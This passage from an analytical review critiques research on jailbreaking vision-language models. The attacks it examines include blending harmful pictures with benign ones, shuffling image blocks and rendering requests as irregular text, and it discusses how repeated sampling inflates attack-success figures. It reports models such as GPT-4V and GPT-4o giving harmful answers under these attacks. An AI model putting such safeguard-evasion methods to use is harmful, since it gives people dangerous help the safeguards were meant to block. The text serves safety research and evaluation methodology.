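| Killing | 24 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Social violence | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0.6 |

Jeong and colleagues say they used around 30 requests per category, but the counts in the table are inferred from their percentages, nearly all of which fit these counts. By those counts, blending succeeded on about 58 of 170 requests (34%), compared with 14% for FigStep-Pro and 2% for the original pictures. The explosives result is therefore far from typical. Blending did even better on hacking, but it had little effect on requests about killing or social violence.

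All the requests in a category shared one harmful picture, so a quirk of the explosives photograph could affect all 30 explosives requests. One further experiment reduces this worry a little. The researchers had an image generator draw the same subject in four unusual styles and blended each version with photographs. Success rates were between 37% and 43%, close to the 33% for the original photograph in that experiment. The effect evidently did not depend on one particular picture, though all five showed the same kind of object.

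That 33% success rate is well below the 63% in the main result for the same category, and average harmfulness was 2.8 instead of 7.1. The paper doesn't say so, but the most likely reason is that the main result used blends made with pictures of printed words, which generally drew more harmful answers than photographs did. If so, the 33% corresponds to the uncertainty score of 7.1 for photographic blends, the highest in the study, and the 63% corresponds to a score of 6.2.

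To measure refusals, Jeong and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases such as apologies. In the explosives category, GPT-4V refused most requests with the original picture and far fewer with blended pictures, at every ratio tested. When the second picture completely replaced the harmful one, the answers became harmless again, as expected. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without exact figures.

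On a different set of requests about physical harm, from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, refusals fell from 19% to 3% with blending and attack success rose from 45% to 84%, apparently also with GPT-4V. Even without blending, GPT-4V was much less safe on this set than on the explosives requests, so the 0% starting point for explosives depends on the requests used. The refusal rates would be too low if the researchers counted refusals only among the answers they had picked as most harmful, because that selection would itself remove most of the refusals.

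### Choosing the most harmful of 45 answers

Jeong and colleagues wanted to measure the greatest risk that an attack could pose, so they did not score a typical answer. They made up to 45 blended versions of the picture for each request and collected an answer to each version. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness, and a second judge, Llama Guard, decided whether the highest-scoring one was unsafe. The success rate is

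$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\Big(\underset{r\in R_i}{\arg\max}\;h(r)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $R_i$ is the set of answers to request $i$, and $h(r)$ is the harmfulness score of answer $r$. The judge $J$ returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

This is a sensible way to test whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, but it doesn't isolate how much blending changes a model's behaviour, because extra tries raise the success rate even if the blending does nothing. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, independently on each try. Over 45 tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-0.98^{45}$, or about 60%.

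In a test with one try per request, the same model could look perfectly safe, since it would have a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, chance of giving no harmful answers to 30 requests. A rise from 0% to 60% could therefore come entirely from the number of tries. Jeong and colleagues don't state how many answers they collected for the original pictures or for the competing attacks, so a reader cannot rule this out from the headline figures.

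A reader also can't infer from the 63% success rate how often individual answers were harmful. With 30 requests and 45 answers to each, there were up to 1,350 answers. Success on 19 requests could mean that anywhere from 19 to 855 of those answers were harmful.

The number of tries also affects comparisons within the study. In the explosives category, merged words succeeded against GPT-4 on only 13% of requests, while blended pictures succeeded against GPT-4V on 63%, although the two models reported similar uncertainty. But the text attack had five tries per request, and the picture attack had 45. If every request is equally vulnerable, 13% in five tries is about 2.7% per try, and 45 tries at that rate would succeed on about 71% of requests. The difference in tries may therefore explain the whole gap between text and pictures.

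These calculations assume that tries are independent, which is doubtful. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a set of harmful text requests, with 25 variants of each, and found that it failed to refuse 4.37% of the variants. If failures were independent and equally likely for every request, about 67% of requests would have had at least one failure. The actual share was 27.7%, so the failures must have clustered on certain requests. If GPT-4V's failures clustered in the same way, an average rate of 2% would produce far less than 60%, and the true rate per answer would have to be higher to reach 63%.

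A fair comparison gives the unaltered request as many tries as the altered one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual practice, which gives them unequal tries, to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They asked a Llama 2 model each of 160 undisguised requests 50 times, with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% for undisguised requests on a single try, and 88% for the study's best attack with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the attack's apparent advantage may have come from repetition.

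They also found that with Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as sampling became more random. More random sampling lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out on a single try, but the small chances added up over many tries.

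Nguyen and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model by repeating each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. Their stricter judge found no harmful answers on a single try, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half of the requests. An informal reading of the answers put the share at about 42%, so judge error cannot explain most of the rise. In another experiment, they changed the number and arrangement of tries for two attacks, and the attack that had led by 64% to 32% then trailed by 16% to 66%. They recommend testing unchanged requests both once and with as many tries as the attack gets.

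Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, as in the past-tense study. The mixup study's two-stage method limits this problem because Llama Guard judges only one answer per request. But GPT-4 can still select the most dangerous-looking harmless answer in the first stage, and Llama Guard may well misjudge it too.

Even so, blending probably did weaken GPT-4V's refusals. Refusals fell in the explosives category at every blending ratio, and the number of tries should have little effect on an ordinary refusal rate. When the second picture also showed something dangerous, GPT-4V tended to refuse to discuss either subject, which would be odd if repetition alone produced the harmful answers. But the rise from 0% to 63% doesn't measure how much weaker the refusals became. To show that, the researchers would need to report the share of harmful answers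 among all 1,350 and the same share for the original picture.

### What counted as a harmful answer

The two judges often disagreed about how bad an answer was. In the self-harm category, blending produced answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe on about seven of 30 requests, yet the average harmfulness score across all 30 was 0.6 out of 10. Even if every other answer scored zero, those seven could have averaged only about 2.6. In the firearms category, by contrast, the average was 7.2 over 17 requests, so the nine or so answers that Llama Guard judged safe must have averaged at least 4.7.

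The instructions for scoring harmfulness were also broad. GPT-4 had to give relevant descriptions a high score even when they were fictional, educational or non-functioning, and even when the answer stressed safety. This suits a developer who wants to catch any potentially harmful answer, but it makes the scores less useful as evidence that a user received real help.

Jeong and colleagues checked the automatic judge's verdicts by reading the answers to the physical-harm requests. They agreed with the judge on 94% of answers to blended pictures and 87% of answers to the originals. That is reassuring, but they were checking their own method's results, and a check of about 31 requests in one category doesn't show how reliable the judge was for self-harm or hacking. In *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found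 that many answers scored as successes in studies of this kind are benign, vague or unrelated to the request.

The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. It reports ten explosives requests on which only blending succeeded, but there should be at least 12, because blending succeeded on about 19 requests, FigStep-Pro on seven, and the other image attacks in the table on none. The counts may come from separate runs, which would give somewhat different results because the sampling is so random. The paper reports no margins of error.

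### Results for GPT-4o and o1

Jeong and colleagues also tested three other models on the physical-harm requests from MM-SafetyBench. The rates are percentages of what appear to be 31 requests.

| Model | Original picture | Best competing attack | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 55 | 79 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 19 | 74 |
| o1 | 6 | 6 | 52 |

The reasoning model o1 was the safest of the three under every condition, but it still had the same weakness. The gap between original and blended pictures was 46 points for o1 and 58 for GPT-4o. If these tests used the same best-of-many scoring as the main experiment, the gaps are overstated for the same reasons. The study did not collect uncertainty scores from either model, so it provides no evidence that uncertainty explains their failures.

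The text version of the attack had much less effect on GPT-4o than blended pictures did. Calculated from the results for the seven categories, merged words succeeded on about 23% of requests and the automated PAIR attack on about 22%. PAIR did better in the social violence and self-harm categories. Any advantage unfamiliar inputs had over ordinary rewording was clearest in pictures, where researchers expect there to be less safety data.

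Since releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI has replaced GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o1 with several newer generations of models. Blending pictures is easy to automate, so developers could have added blends to their safety data in bulk after the paper came out. The results show that safety training left this gap in several leading models of 2023 and 2024, but they are weak evidence about models in use today.

### Did the uncertainty cause the harmful answers?

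Uncertainty and harmful answers rose together when the researchers altered the inputs, which suggests a causal link. But the alterations could have raised both without one causing the other. Jeong and colleagues never changed uncertainty by itself. They also didn't check whether the blends with the highest uncertainty scores were the ones that drew harmful answers, although they had many blends for each request and could have scored each one.

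The best evidence against the causal claim comes from ordinary augmentation. Rotating, skewing or adding noise to the picture raised GPT-4V's uncertainty from 1.2 to 5.4, about 70% of the rise that photographic blends produced. Augmented and blended pictures both had a maliciousness score of 6.7. If GPT-4V refused whenever it judged a request malicious enough, it should have treated the two kinds of picture alike. But attacks with augmented pictures succeeded only slightly more often than those with the originals, and all the mixing methods succeeded more often than augmentation.

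The uncertainty account could still fit the weak result for augmentation if uncertainty matters only above some threshold, between 5.4 and 6.2 on this scale, but this explanation fits a rule to four averages after the fact. Augmented pictures also probably had fewer chances to succeed. They involve no second picture, so the paper's formulas imply only nine answers per request, not 45. With a 2% chance of success per try, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 17% over nine tries and 60% over 45. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the account than it first appears.

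Jeong and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-4V's safety alignment was fairly solid for basic transformations but did not adequately cover mixed images. This is plausible, but it doesn't require uncertainty to be the cause. If safety training had prepared GPT-4V to refuse rotated and noisy images of dangerous objects, it did so without making the model sure of its ratings, so the model can refuse even when it reports considerable uncertainty.

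GPT-4V was more uncertain about blends with photographs (7.1) than about blends with pictures of printed words (6.2), but the printed words generally led to more harmful answers. If uncertainty alone determined the outcome, the photographs would have led to more harmful answers. Printed text in images is a known weak point of vision-language models, so its effect may have hidden the influence of uncertainty. The uncertainty scores also cover only the explosives category, and a difference of 0.9 on a self-reported scale might not hold up in another run. Still, a developer couldn't have used these scores to predict which blends were more dangerous.

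The change of question is another possible cause. The researchers asked GPT-4V about one object with the original picture and about two objects with the blend. A half-harmless request may be harder to refuse, because refusing also means withholding help with the harmless half. This would be a case of competing objectives, which doesn't require the model to be unsure. The researchers could have tested this explanation by asking the two-object question with the pictures side by side instead of blended.

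Uncertainty alone would not explain why GPT-4V answered, even if it played a part. A model that is unsure whether a request is malicious could also refuse, and in earlier tests Gemini's safety settings had blocked harmless pictures after heavy distortion. The explanation must also assume that the model answers by default and refuses only when the signs of harm are strong. Refusal training might produce that default, since most training examples reward helpful answers, but the study didn't test this.

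A better experiment would vary the model's uncertainty while keeping the picture the same, for example by showing GPT-4V a blend with a neutral caption that names both objects. If the caption made GPT-4V more certain, more frequent refusals would support the uncertainty account, but if it kept answering, the cause would have to be something else. The caption could also prompt a refusal directly because it contains the harmful word, so the experiment would need to test the same caption with the original picture for comparison.

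The study shows that GPT-4V, when asked, became less sure that an altered request was malicious. But even the mixed images got maliciousness scores of around 7, so the model may well have recognised the intent well enough and still failed to refuse. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) argues for this rival explanation with evidence from rearranged images.

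## Rearranged images that are understood but not refused

Most people can still recognize a photograph of a bicycle after it is cut into a few large blocks and shuffled, but not after it is cut into many small pieces. Zhou, Peng and colleagues used such rearrangements to test whether a vision-language model can stop refusing a harmful picture while still understanding it. In *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (November 2025, since revised), they argue that a mild change to a picture makes the model less likely to refuse while it still understands the harmful intent. A strong change, they say, also weakens that understanding, so the model refuses less but rarely gives a useful harmful answer.

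They measured attack success on 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench, which also supplied the physical-harm requests in the mixup study. The table gives the success rates in percent for unaltered images and for the mildest and strongest of four levels of rearrangement.

| Model | Unaltered | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 60.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
| Doubao-1.6 (ByteDance) | 57.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |

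All three models were most vulnerable at the mildest level of alteration. The rises of 13 points for GPT-4o and 13.5 for GPT-4.1 are probably real, but Doubao's rise amounts to nine requests and could easily be chance. About half of the requests succeeded with no alteration, so much of this set does not test whether alteration can weaken a refusal.

The researchers found the same rise and fall when they repeated image mixup on these models. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 14.5% with the lightest blending to 26.5% at an intermediate ratio, then fell to 15.0% with the heaviest. Jeong and colleagues had reported 74%. The new rate is a percentage of answers, while theirs probably counted a request as a success if the worst of many answers was unsafe. That difference may explain much of the gap, although the requests and judges also differed. The mixup results need some caution because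 the average harm scores for the heaviest blends are below 1, the lowest score on the judge's printed scale.

### Three conditions for a successful attack

The explanation rests on an identity from elementary probability. Let $s$ be the strength of the change to the picture. Let $C$ be the event that the model still grasps enough of the harmful intent, $R$ the event that it refuses, and $H$ the event that it gives a harmful answer to the request the attacker had in mind. $H$ can occur only if the model has grasped the intent and has not refused. The chance of all three conditions holding is therefore the chance of $H$ itself, and the chain rule splits it into

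$$\Pr(H)=\Pr(C)\cdot\Pr(\text{not }R\mid C)\cdot\Pr(H\mid C,\text{not }R).$$

Writing $A(s)$ for attack success, $I(s)$ for the chance that the intent survives, $r(s)$ for the chance of a refusal given that it does, and $q(s)$ for the chance that the resulting answer is harmful and on target gives

$$A(s)=I(s)\,[1-r(s)]\,q(s).$$

The formula does not assume that grasping the intent and refusing are independent, because $r$ is already conditional on the intent having survived. These invented figures show how it can produce a peak:

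| Change | Intent survives | No refusal | Harmful and on target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.7% |
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 16.2% |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.0% |

Refusals become rarer at every step, yet success falls back at the end because the model understands less and answers badly. Differentiating the logarithm of the identity gives the condition for the peak:

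$$\frac{d\ln A}{ds}=\frac{d\ln I}{ds}+\frac{d\ln(1-r)}{ds}+\frac{d\ln q}{ds}$$

Each term is a proportional rate of change, and the term containing $r$ adds to success while refusals are falling. Success rises as long as the proportional gain from fewer refusals exceeds the combined proportional losses in understanding and answer quality.

The identity follows from how the events are defined, so no experiment could contradict it. It takes evidence to show that refusals weaken sooner than understanding does, and even that would not settle the main dispute, because $C$ requires the model to understand what the user wants but not to recognise it as harmful. A model that understood a request but mistook it for a legitimate question would have a high $I$ and a low $r$, and so would a model that recognised the harm and answered anyway. Separating these cases requires a measure of the model's judgement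 of harm.

### What GPT-4o-mini judged and what it refused

Zhou, Peng and colleagues ran three tests on all of MM-SafetyBench. First, they showed GPT-4o-mini each picture alone, asked for a few key phrases, and used cosine similarity to compare them with the benchmark's phrases. Second, they paired the picture with its harmful question and asked the model to label the request harmful or harmless. Third, they submitted the same pair as an ordinary request and counted explicit refusals. They ran the first two tests five times and the refusal test ten times.

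| Measure | Unaltered | Mildest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: phrase similarity | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini: labelled harmful (%) | 38.80 | 37.64 | 37.87 | 35.85 | 34.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini: refused (%) | 84.11 | 73.52 | 67.98 | 65.52 | 63.08 |
| GPT-5: phrase similarity | 0.189 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5: labelled harmful (%) | 5.61 | 21.64 | 17.44 | 16.76 | 15.54 |
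| GPT-5: refused (%) | 97.74 | 91.10 | 90.36 | 86.00 | 85.23 |

Mild rearrangement cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals by 10.6 percentage points, while the share of requests it labelled harmful fell by only 1.2 points. This gap is the main evidence for the researchers' account. If the model had refused less often because it no longer detected the harm, the share labelled harmful should have fallen about as much as the refusals.

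But the labels are a questionable measure of whether the model recognizes harm. Every request in the test was supposed to be harmful, yet when asked directly, GPT-4o-mini labelled 61% of the unaltered ones harmless. It refused 84% of them, so at least 45% of the unaltered requests were both labelled harmless and refused. The labels did not capture whatever triggered those refusals.

The low starting point also makes it impossible to tell from the averages whether GPT-4o-mini answered any request it recognised as harmful. After mild rearrangement, it labelled 62% of requests harmless and failed to refuse 26%, so every request it answered could have been one it labelled harmless. The same is possible at every other level of rearrangement, and for GPT-5. A table matching each request's label with its refusals would settle the point, and the researchers must have had the data to make one.

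Refusals fell without a comparable fall in the model's stated judgement of harm, which is evidence against the idea that it refused less because it no longer recognised harm. But the figures don't establish that the model had recognised the harm in the requests it answered, so they support a weaker claim than "understood but not refused".

The strongest rearrangement also damaged understanding less than the theory seems to require. GPT-4o-mini's labels fell by 12% in relative terms from start to finish and its phrase similarity by 11%, while the share of requests it did not refuse more than doubled, from 15.9% to 36.9%. If we use the labels for $I$ and the overall refusal rate for $r$, the product of the first two factors doubles. For success to end below its starting point, as it did in the three models in the first table, the quality of the answers, which nobody measured here, would have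 to fall by more than half.

A test on the open model Qwen2.5-VL makes a large fall in answer quality more plausible. The researchers wrote requests as text inside pictures and made the text look increasingly irregular. As the irregularity rose to a moderate level, refusals fell from 58.5% to 36.1% and the attack success rate rose from 42.5% to 56.8%. At the most extreme level, the model refused only 6.1% of requests, but only 10.8% of attacks succeeded. Among failed attacks of this kind on another set of requests, 23.7% contained no refusal because the model had, for example, described the text in the picture or answered too vaguely.

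Their measure of intent fell only from 0.253 to 0.227 while success fell by 46 points, so it may be too insensitive to detect a loss of understanding. With the plainest text, the refusal and success rates add up to 101%, although under the identity a response can't be both a refusal and a success. The excess is small and could come from separate runs or from the judge's errors.

### Why GPT-5 labelled so few requests harmful

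At first glance, GPT-5's results show the same pattern more sharply. Mild rearrangement lowered its refusal rate from 97.74% to 91.10%, while the share of requests it labelled harmful rose from 5.61% to 21.64%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's understanding stayed intact or improved.

Cutting up a picture seems unlikely to help a model understand it. It also seems unlikely that GPT-5 considered 94% of the unaltered requests harmless, since it refused nearly all of them. The paper does not explain the 5.61% figure.

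The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 often refused to do the labelling. If the model is asked whether a request is harmful and replies that it cannot help, its reply contains neither label, and a scoring program would probably count it as wrong. A filter that blocked the input before it reached GPT-5 would have the same effect. Rearrangement would then raise the score by making GPT-5 answer more often. The phrase similarity would rise for the same reason, since a refusal has little in common with a description of a picture.

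The numbers fit this explanation fairly well at first. The share of requests that GPT-5 did not refuse rose from 2.26% to 8.90%, a factor of 3.9, and so did the share it labelled harmful. With stronger rearrangement, the two shares diverged, as they would if the model was also failing to understand some of the content. A count of the replies that contained no label would help check this. Without that count, GPT-5's labels are better evidence about its refusals than about its recognition of harm.

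A separate problem is that GPT-5's harm scores are hard to reconcile with its refusal rates. The judge rated answers from 1 (completely harmless) to 5, and the average rose from 1.45 to 2.24 with mild rearrangement before falling to 1.73. But if 91.10% of answers were refusals with a score of 1, and every other answer scored 5, the average would be only 1.36. Either the judge scored many refusals above 1, or the harm scores and refusal rates came from different sets of answers. The rise and fall in harm may still be real, but readers cannot use the identity to relate it to the refusal rates.

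### Models with few refusals to lose

If the effect comes from weaker refusals, it should disappear in a model that seldom refuses. Zhou, Peng and colleagues compared four versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 168 requests. The version with extra safety training gave no harmful answers when the pictures were unaltered. Mild rearrangement lowered its internal refusal score and led to some harmful answers, and requests succeeded most often at an intermediate level of rearrangement. The standard versions already answered most harmful requests, and rearrangement mainly made those requests less successful.

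This rules out the idea that rearranged images make every model more harmful, but the comparison only weakly supports one explanation over another. A success rate of zero can only rise, and doubt about intent cannot remove refusals from a model that never refused, so an explanation based on uncertainty would predict the same result.

The researchers also used 2,688 answers from these models to predict which attacks had succeeded. A judge scored each answer on how well it reflected the intent and how far it recognised the request as unsafe. A formula using those two scores ranked a random success above a random failure 96% of the time, and adding a score for refusal raised this to 98%. But the scores come from the same answers whose success they predict, and a refusal is almost by definition a failed attack. The researchers describe the analysis as predictive, not causal.

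### Harm and refusal as separate signals

To recognise harm and still answer, a model must be able to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides the best evidence that models can. As with the past-tense failures, the relevant finding concerns the last token of the user's text and the last formatting marker after it. The researchers studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

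At each place, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they examined the model's two kinds of mistake, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An answered harmful request should resemble the refused harmful requests if activations reflect harm, or the answered harmless requests if activations reflect the decision to refuse.

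At the end of the user's text, the hidden states for requests the model handled wrongly grouped by whether the requests were harmful. At the end of the formatting markers, they grouped by whether the model refused the requests, although in Llama 2 this became clear only in the later layers. For example, harmless requests that the model refused grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the user's text, but with other refused requests at the end of the formatting markers.

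The researchers scored each comparison by subtracting an activation's similarity to one average from its similarity to the other, then averaging over layers. For Llama 2, the harm and refusal scores rose together when the model behaved correctly. But requests it wrongly refused had low harm scores, and many harmful requests it answered still had positive harm scores.

The researchers also changed the models' activations to test whether the models use either signal, which correlations alone cannot establish. They defined a harm direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and a refusal direction as the difference between the refused and answered averages. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction had a much weaker effect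 on refusals in the other two models.

Both directions can cause refusals, so that test does not distinguish them. The researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. The correct answer for a harmful request is now a word that signals agreement, while "No" resembles a refusal. If the two directions represent different things, they should have opposite effects on the answer.

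| Intervention on Qwen2 | Answer about harm |
|---|---|
| Harmless request, no change | "No" |
| Harmless request, harm direction added | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless request, refusal direction added | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful request, harm direction subtracted | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful request, refusal direction subtracted | does not shift to "No" |

The harm direction changed the model's judgement, while the refusal direction mostly changed how likely it was to produce refusal wording. Other models and versions of the question gave similar results. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

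The same scores suggest that different attacks affect different signals. Optimised strings of text and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative, so the model apparently did treat those requests as harmless. An attack can therefore succeed by lowering either score, and a result for one attack is poor evidence about another.

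The researchers call their work an existence proof and warn that larger models may encode harm differently. They also tested only text. Their study reports that harm is encoded at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the end of the whole input. Zhou, Peng and colleagues tried to extend the idea to rearranged images with Qwen2.5-VL, but they appear to have swapped the two positions, since they cite the study as reporting the reverse.

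The researchers' main internal result depends on where the model encodes harm and refusal. They selected 100 requests that the model had refused, rearranged each picture ten times, and calculated two scores. The "intent" score compares activations at the end of the whole input before and after rearrangement, and it stayed fairly stable when the rearrangement was mild. The "refusal" score compares activations at the end of the instruction with 50 words typical of refusals, and it fell sharply in the middle and later layers. If the earlier finding holds for Qwen2.5-VL, the stable score was measured at the position that mainly encodes refusal, and the falling score at the position that mainly encodes harm. That would favour the opposite conclusion, that rearrangement first weakened the model's recognition of harm.

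It probably does not establish that either. The intent score measures only whether the activations changed, not whether they moved along a harm direction, so any change in the picture's layout could affect it. Choosing only refused requests also biases the test, because random variation can then only reduce the number of refusals. A better experiment would find the harm and refusal directions in a vision-language model, check them with the question about harm, and measure both as the pictures change.

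### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the same separation. It treats a text request as a long list of numbers that someone can change gradually. Ideally, a model's choice between answering and refusing would depend only on its estimate of how harmful the request is, so a small change that didn't affect the estimate wouldn't affect the refusal either. A refusal-escape direction is a change that breaks this rule by moving the model towards answering while leaving its estimate of the harm the same, to a first approximation.

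The definition takes one subtraction. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model fastest towards answering, and let $U$ contain the directions that affect its reading of the harm. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of $g$ after removing the part that lies in $U$:

$$R=g-P_U\,g$$

Here $P_U$ is the projection onto $U$. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $g$ is $(3,4)$, and only the first number affects the reading of harm. Then $R$ is $(0,4)$. Raising the second number by 0.1 moves the model 0.4 units towards answering without changing its reading of the harm. If $R$ were zero for every harmful input, no small change could have this effect.

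Chen and colleagues prove that $R$ is a sum of contributions from the parts of the network, including its attention layers and the steps that rescale activations. One comes from the end of the network, where the final choice to answer or refuse may depend on information unrelated to harm. Some contributions vanish only under strict conditions, so other parts of the network would have to cancel them.

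This cancellation leads to the claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness. The proof assumes that the relevant quantities are analytic, meaning that their values on any small region determine their values throughout a connected region around it. If the network cancels $R$ exactly for harmful inputs, the cancellation also determines how the same layers act on nearby harmless inputs. If good answers to those harmless inputs require the layers to act differently, no weights can satisfy both requirements.

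The word "exactly" matters because an analytic function can be very small over a whole range of inputs without being small everywhere. For example, $x^{10}$ equals 1 at $x=1$ but stays below 0.001 for all $x$ between 0 and 0.5. Similarly, a network might make $R$ very small for harmful inputs and still behave quite differently on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing $R$ below some threshold may be enough in practice, and that they have not proved their condition for every real model. The theorem is therefore not evidence that developers must accept a large loss of usefulness to get reliable refusals.

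Their experiments covered five attacks and five open text models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They compared harmful requests that a model refused with altered versions that it answered, and found that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. To identify $U$, they assumed that the model's response to the plain request depends on harm alone, and used the direction that most affected refusal for that request as the direction of harm. The space has many thousands of directions, and anything outside that single one counted as preserving the harm. A result near 100% is therefore unsurprising, and the experiments don't independently confirm that the models still recognised the harm.

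The theory still helps describe what a good defence would do. Training on one disguised request after another blocks particular disguises. If a model's refusals depended only on its assessment of harm, a disguise that left that assessment unchanged would not prevent refusal. Attacks that changed the assessment, as persuasion sometimes did, could still work.

### Doubt about the intent or a weaker refusal

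Jeong and colleagues attribute the failure to refuse to the model's uncertainty about intent, while Zhou, Peng and colleagues, who measured something different, attribute it to refusal breaking down before understanding does.

| | Jeong and colleagues | *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the picture | blending it with a second picture | shuffling its parts |
| Question | reworded to ask about two subjects | unchanged |
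| Models tested for recognition | GPT-4V | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 |
| Measure of recognition | ratings of malice and uncertainty | harmful-or-harmless label, key phrases |
| Requests in that measure | explosives only | all of MM-SafetyBench |

The rearrangement tests have a clear advantage because they keep the question the same. GPT-4V may have answered blended requests partly because refusing would also have withheld help with the harmless half. GPT-4o-mini received the same question about the same subject each time, and its refusals still fell by 10.6 points, so changing only the picture can reduce refusals.

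However, a choice between two labels can hide a model's uncertainty. GPT-4V rated blended pictures as less malicious, but its ratings stayed fairly high, and a model that had to choose might label both blended and unblended pictures "harmful". GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty could therefore have risen a lot even though its labels changed little, but nobody measured it. The researchers ran each labelling test five times, and how often the labels changed between runs would give a rough indication of that uncertainty.

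The peak in attack success doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. Under the uncertainty explanation, the same curve could arise because mild changes make the model unsure of the intent, so it refuses less often, and strong changes make it unable to answer.

Results from one transformation may also not hold for the other. Shuffled blocks keep their original colours and sharp details, so a model can still recognise an object from its parts. Blending overlays faint outlines across the whole picture, which could plausibly damage recognition more. The researchers repeated mixup only to measure success and harm scores, not to test what the models recognised, so their explanation of why mixup works is extrapolated from rearranged pictures.

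For rearranged pictures, their account has somewhat better support than one based on lost recognition, mainly because GPT-4o-mini's labels stayed steady. It is still unclear whether uncertainty contributes. A direct comparison would test one model on the same blended and rearranged pictures and record a harm rating, a measure of uncertainty and a refusal rate for each request. Jeong and colleagues would have the stronger case if refusals fell most for the requests with the largest rise in uncertainty, but not if refusals fell just as much where the model remained sure of the harm.

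### When "out of distribution" means "the attack worked"

Both accounts attribute the failure to inputs that the safety data did not cover, but neither group could inspect the safety data of the commercial models it tested. This makes circular reasoning easy. Researchers can infer that an altered image was out of distribution because it got a harmful answer, then explain the harmful answer by saying that the image was out of distribution.

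*Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (2025) tests pictures made up of many unrelated smaller ones, and classifies any input that leads to an undesired output as out of distribution. Undesired outputs include harmful content, off-topic replies and unjustified refusals. This definition makes it circular to say that out-of-distribution inputs cause bad outputs, so the statement explains nothing. A plain harmful request that got past the model by chance would count as out of distribution even if an identical one appeared in the safety data. The paper says that the degree of unfamiliarity cannot be measured directly in closed models, offers a distance measure as an estimate, and describes its theory as still in development.

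Zhou, Peng and colleagues start from a better definition. They measure how far an input is from a dataset by its distance to the most similar example, after a fixed network has converted both into lists of numbers. This measure does not depend on the model's answers, so it could be used to prove the theory wrong. But calculating it requires the dataset, and they never do so. In practice, they vary how much they alter the picture, which may not match its distance from the safety data. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of shuffled pictures, a shuffled picture could be closer to that data than an ordinary photograph.

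Their later summary reintroduces some of the circularity. They define the useful range of mild changes as the one in which refusals drop by a meaningful amount and the loss of intent stays small. Within that range, refusals weaken before understanding by definition, so the only open question is whether the range exists for a given model and type of change.

Basic changes such as noise had little effect on GPT-4V, and Jeong and colleagues suggested that its safety training had covered them. In a paired test on GPT-4.1, Zhou, Peng and colleagues found that noise, compression and shifting the picture could turn a refusal into an answer, while rotation was less effective. Jeong and colleagues' explanation can fit both results if OpenAI covered noise for GPT-4V but not for GPT-4.1. Neither result supports the explanation, because it would also have fit the opposite result.

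The paired test also recorded only changes from refusing to answering, or from a failed attack to a successful one. Some requests would change that way by chance on a second try with the same picture, so the test also needs to count changes in the opposite direction.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by training a model themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, or by adding known examples and checking which refusals return, as Zhou, Peng and colleagues did in a small retraining pilot. Without such a test, the safety data's coverage is an assumption. The researchers acknowledge this, calling the gap in safety data "a conceptual approximation" and not something they measured. They also list other possible reasons refusals might be more fragile than understanding, including a narrower margin between refusing and answering, a mismatch between the goals of pretraining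 and safety training, and the network's design.

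## Adding transformed images to the safety data

If refusals lapse because the safety data leaves out certain kinds of picture, adding those pictures should restore the refusals. Zhou, Peng and colleagues tried this in the pilot at the end of *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*. They retrained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, each on 500 harmful requests rendered as text inside images and paired with refusals. One copy saw the text in regular lettering and the other in irregular lettering, which had weakened the model's refusals in their earlier test. They also mixed in harmless image questions to limit over-refusal.

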